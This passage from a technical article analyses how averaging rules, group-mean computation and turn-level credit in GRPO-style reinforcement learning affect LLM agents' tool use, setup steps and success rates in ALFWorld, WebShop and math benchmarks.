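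More surprisingly, using both corrections gives almost the same direction as using neither (last column), although the ALFWorld success rates differ by 7 to 16 points. The gain must therefore come from small differences in direction that add up over many updates, how much each task counts relative to the others, clipping, or partly from chance. The audit can't distinguish these explanations because it covers one group at a time and involves no training steps.

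### Credit for tool calls

When a model solves math problems with a Python tool, its long failed attempts consist partly of repeated tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* follows a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on such problems with row-counted rewards and per-token averaging. Validation accuracy rose to 39.0% at step 200, then fell to 26.6% at step 500, below the 35% of a reference model without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from an average of 69% up to step 200 to 48% afterwards.

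The paper's explanation starts from the sum of the advantages on all tool-call tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the group. With rewards counted once per turn, this "tool credit" is

$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\,\sigma_{\text{row}}}{N}\,\big(\bar m_+-\bar m_-\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, $\sigma_{\text{row}}$ is the standard deviation of the row-counted rewards, and $\bar m_+$ and $\bar m_-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in successes and failures. The credit is negative whenever failures contain more tool tokens per turn, even if most attempts succeed. Failures had 24 more tool tokens per turn than successes up to step 200, and 122 more afterwards.

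Retries lengthen attempts in which the first tool call fails. In test attempts at step 500, the model called the tool again in the next turn 89% of the time after a failed first call and 12% of the time after a successful one. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failed first call, compared with 107 after a successful one. If the final answer is wrong, a retry that fixes the code gets the same negative advantage as the failed call.

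The paper also calculated tool credit for the same 500 training batches under two averaging rules. Tool credit was negative in 80.8% of batches when tokens were weighted equally and in 8.2% when trajectories were weighted equally. Switching from equal trajectory weights to equal token weights turned the credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the averaging rule. Both calculations use row-counted advantages, so the one with equal trajectory weights matches Mass Alignment alone, which favours successes on every kind of token. After step 200, about 25% of attempts were correct, and correct attempts averaged 2.2 turns, compared with 3.0 for incorrect ones. Treating all the attempts as one large group gives an average advantage of about +0.15 per trajectory, whereas counting each trajectory's reward once would give zero. Some of the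 positive tool credit therefore comes from row counting. If each reward were counted once, equal trajectory weights would make tool credit positive only if tool calls took up a larger fraction of the tokens in successes than in failures.

Negative tool credit also doesn't necessarily push the model away from tools. On the first update, a uniform penalty on the tokens inside a call has an average effect of zero, as does the penalty on any stretch of an attempt that is already bound to fail. The penalty does affect the token that opens the call, because the model could have answered directly instead. Clipping and repeated updates can make the penalty on the other tokens matter too.

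The proposed fix, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), keeps per-token averaging. It raises the advantages of tool-call tokens when their average is negative, compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and trains on calls saved from correct attempts. On a 1.5B model, TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2%, while Dr. GRPO reached 29.0% in the same setup. Credit for particular tokens seems to have mattered more here than the divisor, though the paper doesn't include a training run with per-trajectory averaging.

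### When the averaging rule matters for agents

The ALFWorld and WebShop results suggest that the averaging rule matters most when failures are much longer than successes. In ALFWorld, failures often last 50 turns, and per-trajectory averaging beats per-token averaging by at least 15 points in every run that counts outcomes once. In WebShop, which rule does better depends on the model. Failed attempts in the tool-credit paper's WebShop runs averaged 5.3 turns and successful ones 4.8, which leaves little difference in length for the rule to act on.

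However, even when the length gap is large, the choice of divisor doesn't always change the success rate. Bai and colleagues' failures were 2.4 times as long as their successes, and they divided by a constant of 10 instead of each trajectory's number of steps. This gives long failures much more weight, the opposite of Mass Alignment. Test success was about the same with either divisor throughout training for both 8-billion-parameter models, with one run per setting. The constant did save computation, because agents trained with division by the number of steps took more steps and their responses grew by about a third, to around 240 tokens per step.

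Bai and colleagues argue that dividing by the number of steps penalizes long failures too weakly, so the agent learns to keep going. Their prompt also asks the agent to add to a written memory at every step, so longer episodes lead to longer responses. In one of their checks, a method that trains only on successes but also divides by the number of steps showed a milder form of the same memory growth. They take this as evidence that the divisor is the cause, but weak penalties on failures can't explain growth in a method that never penalizes failures. Running that method with a constant divisor would show whether the divisor contributes to the growth.

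The two studies also found opposite effects on episode length. Equal trajectory weights shortened episodes in ALFWorld, while nearly equal weights lengthened them in web tasks. The difference may come from how the group mean is calculated. Mass Alignment alone still counts every row, which produces advantages that favour short successes, while Bai and colleagues count each trajectory once. Differences in tasks, models and prompts could also explain it.

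The way the code computes the group mean therefore matters as much as the divisor. On ALFWorld, per-token averaging did reasonably well when the group mean counted outcomes by row and badly when it counted them by trajectory, so changing either the divisor or the mean without checking the other can make an agent worse. Developers can check for this problem before training by computing $\sum_i T_iA_i$. If the sum is strongly negative, the setup resembles the one that reached only 38.3% on ALFWorld.

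## Whether long setup phases in successful episodes are reinforced less or more

Per-trajectory averaging reinforces each setup step in a long successful episode less than each step in a short one. Per-token averaging and a constant divisor weight those steps equally, so the long episode counts for more in total. These differences follow from the formulas, but whether an agent learns to prepare is harder to answer. The agent also has to choose setup over quicker approaches, long failures may contain setup too, and many setup steps may not affect the result.

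### Setup and payoff within one episode

All three basic rules give every token in an episode the same weight, so setup's share of the weight depends only on its share of the tokens. In the long success from the bug-fixing example, the 9,000 setup tokens get 75% of the weight and the 3,000 payoff tokens get 25%. If the agent had reproduced the bug and written its test in 3,000 tokens, setup would get 50%, although it would have been just as useful. In code that averages within each turn first, setup's share depends instead on its share of the turns.

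Clipping can break this equality on later updates from the same batch. With a limit of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.05 at sampling time gets no further positive reinforcement once its probability passes 0.06. A token that started at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its reinforcement. The token that begins an unusual kind of setup probably has a low probability, so clipping may stop its reinforcement early while the predictable tokens around it continue to be reinforced.

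### A long success next to the other attempts

Shares of the whole group's weight show the difference between the rules:

| Part of the group | Per-trajectory | Per-token or constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Setup in the long success (9,000 tokens) | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| Payoff in the long success (3,000 tokens) | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| The whole short success (3,000 tokens) | 25% | 9.4% |

The entire setup phase of the careful fix gets less weight than the quick fix under per-trajectory averaging, but three times as much weight when all tokens are weighted equally.

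Switching from per-trajectory to per-token averaging increases the weight of the long successful trajectory only because its 12,000 tokens exceed the group's mean of 8,000. If the long failed trajectory had run to 30,000 tokens, the mean would have been 12,000 and the switch would not have changed the successful trajectory's weight.

Successes shorter than the mean may be common. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which episodes averaged 52 turns. Successful episodes averaged 24,592 tokens, failed ones 34,988, and all episodes 32,212. In a group with these averages, the switch would multiply the weight of a typical success by 0.76, and only successes longer than about 32,000 tokens would gain weight. However, these averages pool many tasks, and a success's length should be compared with the lengths of other attempts at the same task.

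A long success can lose some of its share of the group's weight and still gain weight relative to a short success. Whatever the failures do, per-token averaging stops each token of the short success from getting four times the weight of each token of the long one. That ratio matters more than the long success's share of the group in determining which way of succeeding the agent learns.

### Scores that align or cancel

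How far the setup phase moves the model depends on both the weights and how much its tokens' scores cancel when summed. The sum of all 9,000 setup tokens' scores would be 9,000 times as long as one score if the scores were identical, but typically only about 95 times as long (the square root of 9,000) if they were uncorrelated. The next table compares the push from the setup phase with the push from the whole short success, assuming that individual scores are similar in size.

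| Scores | Per-trajectory | Per-token or constant divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Uncorrelated | 0.43 | 1.7 |

Real setup phases probably fall between these cases. The wording of a file summary has little in common with that of a test script, but a habit such as reading a file before editing it can recur many times.

Scores can also cancel exactly. Suppose that after each setup turn the agent continues preparing with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves on, and that a single logit controls this choice everywhere. Each decision to continue has a score of 0.1 on that logit, and the decision to stop has a score of −0.9, so an episode with $n$ decisions to continue totals $0.1n-0.9$. The average $n$ is nine, which gives a total of zero. A success with that amount of setup therefore doesn't push the agent towards more or less of it, however many tokens the setup contains. A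 success with 15 decisions to continue totals +0.6, and one with three totals −0.6.

If these two successes are in the same group, they provide no evidence that either amount of setup is better. When all tokens are weighted equally, their effects on the amount of setup cancel. But if the episodes have 18,000 and 6,000 tokens, per-trajectory averaging gives each token in the shorter one three times the weight, and the net update favors less setup.

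### The choice to begin setup

Suppose an agent in effect chooses one of three strategies at the start of a task. One always fails, a direct strategy succeeds 50% of the time in 3,000 tokens, and a setup strategy succeeds 80% of the time in 12,000. If the agent chooses the direct and setup strategies 20% of the time each, the baseline is the average success rate, $0.2\times0.5+0.2\times0.8=0.26$. The last column of the table gives the average of $(R-b)/T$ over each strategy's outcomes, which is the quantity that per-trajectory averaging pushes up. The calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

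| Strategy | Probability | Success rate | Tokens | Average advantage | Average advantage ÷ tokens (in $10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 0.6 | 0 | 3,000 | −0.26 | −8.7 |
| Direct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3,000 | +0.24 | +8.0 |
| Setup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 12,000 | +0.54 | +4.5 |

A constant divisor reinforces the setup strategy more than the direct one (0.54 versus 0.24), while per-trajectory averaging reinforces it less (4.5 versus 8.0). Both rules make the two successful strategies more likely and the failing one less likely.

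The reversal ends as the agent improves. In general, let the direct strategy succeed with probability $p_d$ and the setup strategy with probability $p_s$, and let setup take $k$ times as many tokens. Per-trajectory averaging prefers the direct strategy as long as

$$b<p_d-\frac{p_s-p_d}{k-1}$$

Here the right-hand side is $0.5-0.3/3=0.4$, so the rule favours setup once more than 40% of attempts succeed. Because the threshold is always below $p_d$, the reversal can't last once the agent has abandoned the failing strategy. There is no reversal at all if setup multiplies the success rate by more than it multiplies the length. For example, if the direct strategy worked only 10% of the time, setup with an 80% success rate would be favoured at any baseline, because it would succeed eight times as often while using four times as many tokens.

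Late in training, the length divisor can strengthen the preference for setup. At a baseline of 0.6, the direct strategy's value is −3.3 and setup's is +1.7, in the same units. Direct attempts now earn less than the baseline on average, and because they are short, each of their tokens gets a large penalty.

The reversal is therefore mostly a delay, but how much it harms training depends on how common setup is at the start. To estimate the harm, we assume that training changes each strategy's log-probability in proportion to the strategy's value. The next table shows how often the agent uses the two working strategies when its overall success rate reaches 40%. In the lower rows, setup starts at 1%, the direct strategy at 20% and the failing one at 79%.

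| Setup at the start | Averaging rule | Direct strategy at 40% success | Setup at 40% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Constant divisor | 24% | 35% |
| 20% | Per-trajectory | 33% | 30% |
| 1% | Constant divisor | 62% | 12% |
| 1% | Per-trajectory | 77% | 2% |

The delay does little damage if setup is already common. When setup is rare, the constant divisor makes it 12 times as common by this point, while per-trajectory averaging makes it only twice as common. About 64% of groups of eight attempts would then include at least one with setup under the constant divisor, compared with about 15% under per-trajectory averaging.

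From this point, per-trajectory averaging favours setup, but it can only reinforce setup that the agent still tries. If exploration has collapsed by then, the agent may keep using a direct strategy that succeeds half the time. An ordinary gradient step makes this more likely than the calculation suggests, because it changes the logits of rare strategies more slowly.

Episode length alone can't distinguish lost setup from growing efficiency. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, a variant called Skill-Hint produced episodes 41% shorter than plain GRPO's but performed worse when tested without its skills. The paper doesn't attribute the shorter episodes to any particular behaviour, so they may be unrelated to lost setup.

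### Failures after a long setup

Per-trajectory averaging also weakens the penalty when a long setup phase leads nowhere. At a baseline of 0.26, a success has an advantage of +0.74 and a failure −0.26. Dividing by length gives these values per token, in units of $10^{-5}$:

| Outcome | Direct strategy (3,000 tokens) | Setup strategy (12,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +24.7 | +6.2 |
| Failure | −8.7 | −2.2 |

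Liu and colleagues pointed out both effects for single answers, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the same point for agents. Dividing by length makes an agent slower to learn useful setup and to drop useless setup. A strategy that spends 12,000 tokens exploring and succeeds 10% of the time has a value of −1.3, compared with −5.3 for one that succeeds equally often but takes 3,000 tokens.

Long failures also prolong the preference for the direct strategy. If the failing strategy takes 14,000 tokens instead of 3,000, per-trajectory averaging penalizes it less and the baseline rises more slowly. With setup starting at 20%, when the agent reaches 40% success it uses the direct strategy 35% of the time and setup 28%, compared with 33% and 30% when failures take 3,000 tokens.

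### Signal dilution in routine turns

In the three-strategy example, a single choice makes all the difference. Once an agent has decided to reproduce the bug, it may not matter whether it runs the full test suite, runs only the failing test or reads a saved log. *Drowning in Routine* calls such turns *routine*. Formally, a state is routine if the distribution of the final reward is the same whichever available action the agent takes there. Otherwise it is critical. *Decision density* is the expected number of critical states in an episode divided by the number of turns:

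$$\rho=\frac{\text{expected number of critical states}}{\text{number of turns}}$$

Under GRPO, routine turns add noise to each sample, although their contributions average to zero. A turn-level method with a perfect critic (value model) would give these turns an advantage of exactly zero and avoid that noise.

If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns are added, the variance of GRPO's update grows in proportion to the number of turns. Its standard deviation grows with the square root, and the useful signal stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio of the turn-level method therefore exceeds GRPO's by a factor that grows as

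$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{trajectory}}}\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The result assumes that the squared size of the summed routine scores grows in proportion to the number of routine turns, as in the uncorrelated case above. The assumption fails if the model becomes almost certain of its routine actions, because their scores are then close to zero and add little noise. Errors in the critic also narrow the gap. If they add variance $\sigma^2$ per turn, the ratio grows only as $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$, so a critic helps with rare decisions only if it is accurate.

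*Drowning in Routine* tests the law in Diluted Doors, an artificial environment in which a small transformer must choose the correct door in a series of rooms. Routine rooms, where every path is equivalent, separate these choices, and adding more of them lowers the density without changing the decisions that count. Over a fifty-fold range of density, the fitted exponent was −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. The turn-level method's signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 times GRPO's with no routine rooms and 17.4 times GRPO's with 50 per decision.

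The effect on training was much smaller. Without routine rooms, the two methods needed about the same number of training steps to reach an average reward of 0.9. With 50 routine rooms per decision, GRPO needed 2.1 times as many as the other method. This second test estimated turn values by sampling extra continuations, so its critic was imperfect.

A long setup phase may well have low decision density, but no one has measured the density of real agent episodes. Diluted Doors also can't be used to compare the averaging rules, because every path through it has the same number of turns, and the rules give every attempt the same relative weight when lengths are equal.

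Dividing an episode's gradient by any number scales the signal from its critical turns and the noise from its routine turns by the same factor. A different averaging rule can therefore change how much a long episode counts relative to others, but it can't give extra weight to the few setup decisions that mattered.

### Actions that only lengthen an episode

The proof that routine turns contribute zero to the gradient on average requires the number multiplying their scores to depend only on the rewards in the group. GRPO's ordinary advantage meets this condition, but an advantage divided by the episode's length doesn't. Per-trajectory averaging therefore makes an action more or less likely even if the action changes only the episode's length.

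Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026), in *TSBPO*, give a minimal example. A model can write a response of one token or of two, both get a reward of zero, and the baseline $b$ is positive. The model writes the longer response with probability $q$. Without a length divisor, the expected update is zero. With one, it is

$$-b\,\nabla_\theta\Big[(1-q)\cdot1+q\cdot\tfrac12\Big]=\frac{b}{2}\,\nabla_\theta q$$

so training makes the longer response more likely, although it is no better. In GRPO, a positive baseline of this kind arises when other attempts at the same task succeed and this one can't.

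The same effect sets a price on setup steps that do help. Suppose an episode would take $T$ tokens and succeed with probability $r$, and the agent could add a check that costs $\Delta$ tokens and raises that probability by $\delta$. With a constant divisor, any positive $\delta$ is enough to favour the check on average. Per-trajectory averaging favours it only if

$$\delta>(r-b)\,\frac{\Delta}{T}$$

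If a 12,000-token episode has a 90% chance of success and the baseline is 0.5, per-trajectory averaging discourages adding a 2,000-token check unless the check raises the chance of success by at least 6.7 percentage points. Training therefore discourages checks that help only modestly. If the episode has a 10% chance of success instead, the averaging encourages the extra 2,000 tokens even if they are padding or lower the chance of success to 4%.

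Removing the divisor isn't always enough to prevent this. Length also affects the weighting through the group mean if the code counts rewards once per turn, as in the pipelines that Zhang and colleagues corrected. It has a weaker effect through the token count in per-token averaging.

### How the signal is spread over tokens and turns

Two experiments measure where the useful signal in agent training comes from, though neither separates setup from the later steps that complete the task. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) compares the tokens of an action, such as a move in a puzzle or a search query, with the reasoning before it. Before training, actions made up 3% to 15% of the output, depending on the task and model, so weighting all tokens equally gives most of the update to reasoning.

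They scored each token with a quantity they call energy, which they treat as a measure of how uncertain a fixed copy of the model is about the next token. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they tested whether average energy was higher for prompts on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The rank correlation between energy and the variance of the rewards was 0.54 for action tokens and about zero for reasoning tokens.

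This is only indirect evidence about credit, because a correlation across prompts doesn't show that changing the action tokens would change the outcome, and reasoning may determine the action that follows it. Energy is also a loose measure of uncertainty. It is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes the energy without changing the probabilities.

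The training results are more persuasive. ActFocus, the method from He, Zhu and colleagues, reduces the weight on reasoning tokens and adds weight to high-energy action tokens. If actions make up 4% of the output and reasoning tokens keep a tenth of their weight, actions get 29% of the total before any weight is added. With PPO, ActFocus improved final success in every setting they tested. In WebShop, for instance, the share of purchases that matched the request rose from 22.7% to 36.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model. ActFocus also made GRPO training more stable.

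Giving reasoning no weight eventually made training collapse in WebShop, where keeping 30% worked best. On Sokoban, 10% was best. He, Zhu and colleagues explain that shopping requires the agent to keep improving how it rewrites queries, gathers evidence and compares products. Much of this preparatory work happens in the reasoning. A rule that favours actions could therefore give setup done in reasoning too little credit if it goes too far, although it would strengthen setup that consists of actions, such as opening a file.

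In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic alongside a search agent and recorded the critic's predicted reward at every token the agent wrote, in 2,048 episodes of about eight turns each. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variance in these predictions, so the predicted reward mostly stayed near one level within a turn and changed from one turn to the next.

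However, turn boundaries accounted for only 9.2% of the squared changes in the critic's prediction between neighbouring tokens, because many small fluctuations within turns add up. The measurements also come from a single training run, and the prediction can change because of what a search returns as well as what the agent searched for. The results are consistent with some turns mattering much more than others, but they don't show whether those turns come early or late.

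Ren, Yang and colleagues used the critic to give each turn its own advantage and then adjusted it for individual tokens. Their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 48.1% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. Giving every token in a turn the same advantage lowered the score to 41.8%, so most of the gain over GRPO depended on the token-level adjustment.

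The method may also be biased against early setup. It multiplies a change in the predicted reward by 0.8 for every turn between that change and the action receiving credit. If the benefit of a setup step comes ten turns later and the critic's prediction doesn't rise until then, the step gets only 11% of the credit. An accurate critic would avoid this by raising its prediction as soon as the setup succeeds. Weaker discounting would give early steps more credit, but raising the factor to 0.85 lowered the benchmark score to 46.4%, in one run per setting.

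### Measuring the reinforcement of setup steps

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent under different averaging rules and measured how strongly each rule reinforces setup, such as gathering information, finding tools or obtaining access. The closest is the tool-credit calculation in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, which reweighted the same training batches under two rules but did not train a separate agent under each.

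Its formula applies equally well to setup. Let $m_i$ be the number of setup tokens in attempt $i$, and let setup credit be the sum of their weights times their advantages. The difference between the two rules is

$$C_{\text{token}}-C_{\text{trajectory}}=\frac{\text{Cov}\big(T_i,\ \tfrac{m_i}{T_i}A_i\big)}{\bar T}$$

In the bug-fixing group, suppose that the long failure also spent 10,000 of its 14,000 tokens on setup and that the short attempts had none. Per-trajectory averaging gives setup a credit of $(0.75-0.714)/4$, or about +0.009. Per-token averaging gives it $(9{,}000-10{,}000)/32{,}000$, or −0.031. Per-token averaging gives more weight to setup in both the long success and the long failure, so the total can turn negative. As with tool calls, negative credit doesn't by itself mean that the agent will do less setup.

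A developer who wants to reinforce useful setup can also give the relevant steps their own advantage instead of relying on the divisor. TACA's comparison of attempts with and without tools does this for the decision to use a tool. For each prompt, it adds

$$U=\frac{n}{n+\eta}\big(\bar R_{\text{tool}}-\bar R_{\text{no tool}}\big)$$

times a fixed strength to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call. It subtracts the same amount from the tokens that open a direct answer. Here $n$ is the number of attempts in the smaller of the two sets, and $\eta$ reduces the correction when that number is low. Because the comparison counts every attempt once, length has no effect on it. In the three-strategy example, it would compare 0.8 for setup with 0.125 for everything else. Removing this part of TACA lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in mathematics by 2.7 points. The correction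 still needs attempts of both kinds, so it can't help with setup that the agent never tries.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* likewise computes an advantage for every turn, to credit particular information-seeking actions. Yu, Mu and Zhang go further and test the value of a stretch of an episode by returning to a state the agent has already visited, sampling at least four new continuations, and comparing the average final reward that follows each branch. Suppose a success earns 10 points, 40% of the episodes through one branch succeed, and all episodes through its four sibling branches fail. The first branch scores 4, and the average over the five branches, which counts each branch once regardless of length, is 0.8. Every turn in the first branch therefore gets a credit of +3.2, and every turn in the others gets −0.8.

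They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model from successful episodes by GPT-5.6 Sol, then trained it this way. It completed 96.6% of unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld and 81.1% of WebShop tasks. They ran each configuration only once and changed several things at the same time, so these scores don't show how much the branching contributed. A researcher could use the same replay to measure setup directly by returning an agent to the moment before it began preparing, sampling continuations with and without the setup, and tracking how the probability of choosing setup changes under each averaging rule.
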